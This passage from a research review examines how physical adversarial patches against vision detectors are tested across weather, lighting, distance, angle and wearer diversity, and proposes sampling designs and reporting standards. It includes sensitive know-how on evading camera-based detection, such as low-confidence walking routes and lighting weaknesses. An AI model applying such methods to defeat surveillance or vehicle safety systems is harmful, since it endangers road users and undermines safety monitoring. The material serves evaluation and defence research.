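The paper's own table gives a more mixed answer. It compares patches made with and without simulated weather effects, using three patch layouts and two kinds of test image. In all six comparisons, patches made without weather effects reduced objectness more, but patches made with them left the detector with a lower mean average precision. For roof patches in normal images, for example, precision was 4.1% with weather effects and 6.0% without. By that measure, the simulated weather made the attacks slightly stronger.

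The two measures can give conflicting results because objectness reduction averages how far each car's score falls, while average precision depends on whether real cars still score above false detections. Woo and Lee made the patches to lower objectness and treat that reduction as the main measure. A defender would care at least as much about missed cars. Simulated weather seems to have made little consistent difference in these tests.

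Their physical results add no second real-world test, because they are the figures from Du and colleagues.

### Weak spots without any attack

Position and lighting can lower a detector's confidence even when nobody is trying to fool it. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) filmed a person with no adversarial pattern at three distances from 2.5 to 10 m, facing eight directions, with the camera at three heights. They filmed every combination for a minute in each of four settings (morning, afternoon, night and a laboratory) and averaged the detector's confidence over each video.

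Faster R-CNN detected the person with almost complete confidence from every position in the morning and afternoon. In the worst position, its average confidence fell to 0.55 at night and 0.57 in the laboratory. It had particular trouble when the person stood side-on to the camera.

More light did not always raise YOLOv3's confidence. With the camera 1.8 m up and the person 10 m away, its confidence averaged over the eight directions was 0.32 in the morning, when direct sun lit the scene, and 0.84 at night. In a few positions, its confidence was 0 for a person in plain view.

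Detection confidence also varies across the picture on real streets. The researchers ran five detectors on recordings of Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco, mapped the average confidence in each part of the picture, and computed walking routes through the low-confidence areas. For Faster R-CNN, the highest confidence along such a route averaged 0.71, compared with 0.80 on direct or random routes. This is a modest reduction, and the walker would still often be detected.

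Even a weak patch could hide someone at dusk, so a researcher who tests a patch then can't reuse patch-free control images taken at noon.

### Who wears the patterns

Some tests leave out most kinds of people. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers about patches, caps, T-shirts and glasses meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. Six had 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 testers, 25 in total, and the seventh did not give a number. Only three papers reported any of the testers' age, gender or race, and only one reported all of them.

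When Albert and colleagues asked for details, they found that researchers had often tested the patterns on themselves, friends or colleagues. The clothing tests rarely varied people's height or weight, or how they wore the clothes, so most don't show whether these differences matter.

Tests on a few people are weak evidence. If a pattern hid all five people in a random sample, it could still fail on up to 45% of the population, at the 95% confidence level. With a sample of one, the upper limit is 95%. Friends and colleagues are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

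The critique also covers ethics. None of the seven papers described a consent procedure or formal approval, and only one discussed possible harm to the participants. Advocates who wanted to use such patterns in dangerous situations had approached several of the reviewers. Someone who trusts a shirt that has worked on one researcher could be arrested if it fails.

Albert and colleagues chose their seven papers partly for press coverage, so the sample may not represent the field as it was in 2020. They recommend testing a wider range of bodies, skin tones and viewpoints, describing the method in enough detail to repeat, and stating the limits of a test in the introduction and conclusion. Bagley and colleagues report informed consent for their tests with real people. Small samples remain common. The physical test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, for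 example, used one pedestrian.

### Why researchers leave these conditions out

The simplest reason for leaving out conditions is that testing them takes time and money. The full grid for the 2017 stop sign has 35 combinations of distance and angle. Photographing each in five kinds of weather would take 175 photographs, and a clean control for each would bring the total to 350 before any repeats. Bagley and colleagues name time and expense as a major obstacle to physical testing.

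Some tests also need permission or carry risks. Du and colleagues say they left out some combinations because they needed civil aviation approval, depended on staff being available and couldn't control the surroundings. Yuan and Zhang say repeated driving tests are often unsafe. Filming an altered stop sign from a moving car at night in the rain, for example, would require a closed road.

Weather also changes during a test. Fog can lift halfway through, and the next fog will have a different density. In their survey of attacks on face recognition, Wang and colleagues call for standardised test environments. These would make comparisons fairer, but if everyone adopts the same dry, well-lit room, the tests will not show how attacks perform in other conditions.

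Limited tools and weak incentives also contribute to these gaps. *UNDREAM* (2025), which presents a simulator for adversarial attacks, notes that existing datasets and simulators offer little systematic control over light and weather. Albert and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful attack may be hard to publish. A researcher whose patch fails in the rain therefore has little reason to keep testing it there.

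### Do the gaps flatter attacks?

A test in dry daylight overstates how dangerous a pattern would be over a year if the pattern fails in rain or darkness. Several results suggest that this happens. *PADetBench* (2024), a simulated comparison of many attacks, found that weather, distance and viewing angle easily changed the results, and that attacks did worse than their original papers had reported, partly because the detectors were newer and more robust. The desert patches failed completely, though probably because of scale.

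Attackers could also optimise for bad weather, as they already do for distance. The thermal clothing kept nearly all its effect in fog, and the indoor patches kept working outdoors. Bad weather also weakens the detector. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the attack success rate peaked at about 79% in foggy rain and on a clear night, although a detector may also miss more people without adversarial objects in those conditions.

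Preparing for many conditions tends to involve a trade-off, however, as Cheng and colleagues found with distance. The two aerial studies suggest that adding random weather to the optimisation does not easily solve the problem.

Leaving conditions untested probably makes most published patterns look more effective than they are, since their makers seem to have planned mainly for dry conditions and reasonable light. This doesn't help a defender much if the attacker can choose the day, since a sticker that works only in dry weather would work on most days in Los Angeles.

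The importance of an untested condition also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a pattern on a road sign succeeds 80% of the time in dry daylight. If it always fails in rain, and rain falls 10% of the time, its overall success rate is 72%. If it also always fails in the dark, which lasts about half the hours in a year, the rate falls to 36%. The drop per passing car would be smaller because fewer cars pass at night, but for a sign that stays up all year, darkness is probably a more important gap than rain or snow.

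## How can a test cover more conditions at reasonable cost?

Suppose a researcher wants to photograph a patched road sign from seven distances, seven azimuths and three camera heights, at five light levels and in four kinds of weather. That makes 7 × 7 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 2,940 combinations, or 29,400 photographs at ten per combination. At one photograph every 20 seconds, including the time to move the camera, this takes about 163 hours, or four working weeks. Clean controls double the time, and the wait for fog or snow could add months.

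Some cells can't occur. If the brightest light level is direct sun, it occurs only in clear weather, which removes 441 cells. The other 2,499 are still far too many for most budgets, so the researcher has to pick a small share of them, and each way of picking misses something different.

### Changing one condition at a time

The smallest plan starts from one baseline cell, such as 6 m away, head-on, in ordinary daylight and clear weather. The researcher then varies each condition in turn while keeping the others at baseline. This takes 22 cells, or 220 photographs: the baseline, six more distances, six more azimuths, two heights, four light levels and three kinds of weather.

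The plan can't detect interactions, which occur when the effect of one condition depends on another. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes an example in which engineers try this plan, discover this limitation, and switch to testing all 16 combinations of a low and a high value for each of four factors.

Testing every combination of five conditions, using only the two ends of each range, takes 32 cells. This design can detect interactions between conditions, but it would miss a gap in the middle of a range, like the one in Wang and colleagues' simulated approach to a stop sign.

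### An imaginary patch

A hypothetical example shows how much an interaction between distance and azimuth can matter. Suppose a patch works up to 14 m away when the camera is head-on, and loses 2 m of range for every 10° the camera moves to the side. The table covers seven distances and seven azimuths. L marks the seven cells in a design explained below.

| Distance | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
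|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | yes | yes | yes (L) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 m | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (L) | no |
| 6 m | yes | yes (L) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8 m | yes | yes | yes | yes | no (L) | no | no |
| 10 m | yes (L) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 12 m | yes | yes | no | no (L) | no | no | no |
| 14 m | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no (L) |

The patch works in 28 of the 49 cells, or 57%. A researcher who changes one condition at a time from a baseline of 2 m and 0° photographs only the top row and left column. The patch works in all 13 of these cells, so the researcher reports a 100% success rate and concludes that neither distance nor angle matters.

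With a baseline in the middle, at 8 m and 30°, the patch succeeds in 7 of 13 cells, or 54%, which is close to the true figure. But the researcher would wrongly infer that the patch works only up to 8 m and up to 30°, an area of 16 cells, and would miss that it also works at 14 m from the front and at 60° close up.

### Spreading the photographs out

A researcher can also choose cells at random. A random sample includes combinations of distance and angle and gives the right success rate on average, but a small one often leaves large gaps.

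Latin hypercube sampling, which McKay and colleagues proposed in 1979, spreads the sample more evenly. For n photographs, the researcher divides the range of each condition into n equal intervals and picks positions so that each interval contains exactly one photograph. The seven cells marked L include each distance and each azimuth exactly once. The patch works in four of them, or 57%.

That exact match is lucky. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (Lin and Tang, 2022) explains that the points in a Latin hypercube can fall roughly along a diagonal and leave much of the range untested. In the example, one such diagonal runs from 2 m and 60° to 14 m and 0°. It also contains every distance and azimuth once, but the patch works in all seven of its cells.

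| Design | Cells | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 49 | 28 | 57% |
| One condition at a time, from 2 m and 0° | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| One condition at a time, from 8 m and 30° | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Latin hypercube, well spread | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Latin hypercube, on the diagonal | 7 | 7 | 100% |

Over all possible Latin hypercubes with seven cells, the average success rate is 57% and the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points. For seven cells chosen purely at random it is about 17 points. Lin and Tang give the general formula behind this difference:

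variance of the average ≈ (1/n) × (Var[f] − Σ Var[f_j])

Here f is the result as a function of the conditions, and f_j is the part that depends on condition j alone. The formula for simple random sampling is the same but without the sum. Spreading the points evenly along each condition therefore removes the uncertainty from each condition separately, but not the uncertainty from interactions. For the imaginary patch, distance and angle acting separately account for two-thirds of the variation. The advantage would be smaller for a patch whose behaviour depended mostly on particular combinations of conditions.

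Lin and Tang describe two ways to avoid bad Latin hypercubes. One is to use a maximin design, the Latin hypercube whose two closest points are as far apart as possible. The other starts from an orthogonal array, a table in which any two columns contain every pair of values equally often. Suppose a test has nine photographs and four conditions, and each condition is split into low, middle and high thirds. For any two conditions, this method places exactly one photograph in each of the nine combinations of thirds. Coverage gets much harder as conditions are added, and Lin and Tang call filling a space of many dimensions with few points "very ambitious, if not hopeless".

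These designs come from computer experiments, in which the same input always gives the same output, so repeats are pointless. Photographs can vary even under the same conditions, so it makes sense to repeat some cells. Testers of AI software also use Latin hypercube sampling. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes a tool that uses it to draw 100 test environments for autonomous agents.

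Taking fewer repeat photographs in each cell lets a test cover more cells with the same total. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* used 180 photographs across nine cells. The same number would allow three in each of 60 cells, which is enough to flag most of the cells where results vary from one photograph to the next.

### Covering every pair of conditions

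Software testers use another method, pairwise testing, in which they choose a small set of tests so that every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied it to pictures of a child crossing the road in front of a car. Their ten conditions, including time of day, fog, rain and the child's contrast with the background, allow 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after they excluded some they treated as impossible, such as a wet street with no reflections.

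A set of 21 tests can cover all 321 possible pairs of conditions, and a set of 73 can cover every combination of three conditions. In experiments, 21 random tests missed about 28 pairs, and 50 random tests missed about three. Eight existing scenes covered 175 of the pairs, and software found 15 more tests that covered the rest.

For the road sign, 49 well-chosen cells cover all 264 pairs of values, if we ignore the impossible ones. At ten photographs per cell, the test needs 490 photographs, a sixtieth of the number needed for the full grid.

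Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. A wet sign, a low sun and a wide viewing angle might together produce a glare that no two of them would. Pairwise testing also makes failures harder to explain, because each combination of distance and azimuth appears under only one light level and one kind of weather. The argument for stopping at pairs is that one or two conditions cause most faults in ordinary software, such as that in spacecraft and medical devices, but neural networks may not behave that way. Gladisch and colleagues measured how many pairs a test set covers, not how many of a model's errors it finds.

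### Searching for the edge

A researcher who mainly wants to know where a patch stops working can use each result to choose the next camera position. For the imaginary patch, the search starts at 14 m and 0°. After each success the camera moves 10° further to the side, and after each failure it moves 2 m closer. This traces the whole edge of the envelope in 13 photographs, as many as were used to get the misleading 100%.

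The search assumes that moving closer or nearer to head-on never makes the patch fail. Real patterns break this assumption, including the patch by Cheng and colleagues that hid people better at 15 m than at 5 m. A search starting near Wang and colleagues' stop sign would find that the pattern stops working at about 5 m and would never reach the greater distances where it works again.

*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) reports the same weakness in boundary searches more generally. In one test problem, two adaptive methods located the boundary less accurately than random sampling because they tended to miss whole regions of it. Including some random or evenly spread positions is a precaution that takes little extra work.

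Noise is also worst at the edge, where a patch succeeds in about half of the photographs. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025) refines a grid adaptively and allows for noise, for cases where each measurement is expensive or noisy. A sweep needs only a simpler version, with more repeats near the edge and fewer where the outcome is clear.

The success rate over the photographs of an edge search is a poor measure of how many conditions a patch works in. The search above gives 7 successes in 13, or 54%. A patch that worked at every distance when viewed head-on, but only at 2 m when viewed from any other angle, would also give 7 successes in 13, although it would work in only 27% of the cells.

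### Random views in a projector test

In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) test an attack on image classifiers from random camera positions. The attack projects a faint pattern of light onto an object. They photographed each object from 18 positions, built a 3D copy of it, and optimised one pattern to work from all 18 views against three classifiers. They then projected the pattern onto the object and photographed it from 20 new random positions.

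Testing from views that weren't used in the design is a good choice, because attacks tend to succeed most often near the views the attacker planned for. Across five objects, the classifiers gave a wrong label in 75% of cases and the attacker's chosen label in 32%. The best rates for two earlier projector methods were 58% and 19%. The comparison is fair because the researchers photographed every method's pattern from each position before moving the camera.

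For one object, an envelope, all 20 views were taken from between 0.63 and 0.75 m away, so the test can't show much about distance. Their azimuths run from 57° left to 47° right, but none fall between 19° left and 10° right, where the view is most nearly head-on. Latin hypercube sampling over the same range would have put one view in each 5.2° interval, so no gap could have been wider than about 10°.

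The 75% also lacks a clean control. For each classifier, Han, Deng and Huang treat the label it gives most often to the object under plain grey light as correct, and count any other label as a success. If a classifier already mislabels the plainly lit object from one of the test positions, that position still counts as a success.

The choice of objects affected the success rate about as much as the choice of method. In a second experiment, the same 18-view method had a success rate of 91% on three new objects, 16 points higher than on the original five. That difference is about as large as the method's lead over the best earlier one. Testing the original five objects from twenty more views would not have revealed it.

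### Virtual scenes

Adding test conditions in a virtual scene costs almost nothing. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built AttackScenes, a set of ten indoor and ten outdoor virtual scenes, each with 18 cameras and three light levels. This produces 20 × 18 × 3 = 1,080 pictures of every pattern. They dressed a virtual person in clothes and accessories with patterns on three, seven or eight areas, and recorded how often the detector Faster R-CNN still found the person.

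Every camera photographs every scene at every light level, so the test can detect interactions between camera, scene and light level. It can't separate the effect of distance from that of angle or height, because all three change together from camera to camera.

Huang, Gao and colleagues conclude that attacks are generally weaker in the dark, but their figures support this for only one of the two main versions of the detector. With patterns on three areas of a standing person, the version built on a network called VGG-16 found the person in 64% of pictures in the darkest light and 18% in the brightest. The version built on ResNet-101 found the person in 73% and 70%. In eight of the nine combinations of pose and pattern set, the ResNet-101 version found the person slightly more often in the brightest light, so the attack was slightly weaker there.

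Virtual scenes are less realistic than photographs. The researchers also photographed real volunteers wearing the patterns, with 18 photographs per set of patterns, and reported similar trends, but the individual figures differ quite a bit. With patterns on eight areas, the VGG-16 version detected a standing person in 7% of the virtual pictures and 17% of the real ones, but a sitting person in 46% of the virtual pictures and 22% of the real ones. The simulation therefore made the attack look too strong on standing people and too weak on sitting people.

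### Conditions taken from real roads

In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues start from real photographs and use software to add only the patch. They took 14,651 road signs from 8,433 street photographs and estimated the position of each sign's corners and how the light affects the sign. The software warps the patch to fit the corners and relights it as P′ = αP + β, where P is the patch, α sets its contrast and β its brightness. They count an attack as successful only if the detector finds the same sign when the patch is absent.

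They compared this with a simpler test that pastes a drawn sign onto random backgrounds. A 10-inch square patch fooled Faster R-CNN on 73% of the drawn signs and 39% of the real ones. Much of the gap probably comes from lighting. When they left out the relighting step, the success rate rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for another detector, YOLOF, while perspective made less difference.

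The collection could also supply the weights for an average, because it shows signs at the sizes, angles and lighting found in people's photographs of real streets. A researcher could weight each cell of a sweep by the share of signs in that band of size, angle and brightness. Suppose 70% of signs are under 50 pixels wide, and a patch succeeds on 10% of those and 80% of larger ones. The weighted success rate is 31%, while counting the two bands equally gives 45%. Lin and Tang note that a Latin hypercube can include such weights from the start by using equally likely intervals instead of equally wide ones.

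Size in pixels works better than distance for this purpose. The photographs don't show whether a stop sign is 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, so an estimate of its distance could be wrong by a factor of two, but anyone can measure its width in pixels. Street photographs also only approximate the view from a particular car, which records many frames of each sign as the car approaches.

A patch added by software can't curl, fade or produce glare, and two numbers per sign can't represent a shadow that covers half of it. Hingun and colleagues checked their rendering against 44 pairs of real photographs, each pair taken with and without a patch, but they measured how closely the patch's position and colours matched, not whether the attack succeeded equally often.

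### Projecting instead of printing

Printing is slow, and it changes the patch. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* tested five objects with patches made for two detectors. Adding the patches to the pictures with software lowered the detectors' average confidence in the objects from 0.97 to 0.66, but stickers from a professional printer lowered it only to 0.90.

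PAPLA projects the patch onto the object instead of printing it, photographs the result, adjusts the patch and repeats. Without printing between trials, the researchers could test all 81 combinations of conditions in their grid, using a model car 33 cm long. They published the result of each run, so readers can look for interactions between factors, but their own significance tests treat each factor separately.

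With a projector, a researcher can show a blank, random noise and several patches within seconds once the camera is in place. Han, Deng and Huang waited only 0.2 seconds between projecting a pattern and taking the picture. But someone still has to move the camera and wait for the weather. Bagley and colleagues can also switch patterns quickly with their screen and cardboard cut-outs. Scale models take up less space, and Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes reduce the number of camera positions needed.

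The method has several costs:

- The object must stay still and have a solid surface. A bicycle has too little surface to project onto, and a moving car would leave the pattern behind.
- The surface must be light. On white, light grey and yellow cups, the patch lowered the detector's confidence by 100%, but on blue and orange ones by only about 45%.
- The projector lights the area around the patch as well, so part of the effect may come from the extra light.
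- PAPLA makes a new patch for every cell, so its grid doesn't trace the envelope of any one patch.

The model car also limits the distances that can be tested. Beyond 1.5 m, the detector did not find the car even without a patch. The patches worked best at 1.5 m, where the detector was already close to missing the car.

A sensible plan would still photograph the printed object, but use simulation or projection to choose the conditions. A researcher could search there for the boundary where the attack stops working, photograph the printed object on both sides of it, and add some randomly chosen conditions elsewhere to catch regions the simulation got wrong.

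### What to report

Whatever the design, readers can judge a sweep much better if its report includes the following.

1. The range of each condition and the sampling plan, fixed before the first photograph, with a reason for each. A researcher who decides where to stop after seeing the results can stop just before the patch fails. In an edge search the positions can't be fixed in advance, but the rule for choosing them can. The plan should list the design views too, so that readers can see how far the test goes beyond them.

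2. Pixels on target in every cell, both in the original photograph and after any shrinking, so that readers can compare tests with different lenses and object sizes.

3. Illuminance in lux at the object's surface, with the camera's exposure settings, so that another group can set up the same light.

4. The number of photographs and successes in every cell, including cells where the attack failed, with the clean control beside each. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, print clean scores this way in a software test. One patch lowered average precision to 10.6% in the corner of the picture it was made for, and to 53.0% in the opposite corner. The clean scores were 76.1% and 80.0%, so the patch still had some effect there. They left out their results for changes such as brightness and weather because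 the observations disagreed. Publishing the conflicting results would have told readers more, since the disagreement might itself be an interaction.

5. The weights behind any single figure, and where they come from, since they can change the figure as much as they did for the 2017 graffiti stickers. If the report gives the result for every cell, a reader who cares about a different road or camera can apply other weights without taking a single new picture.
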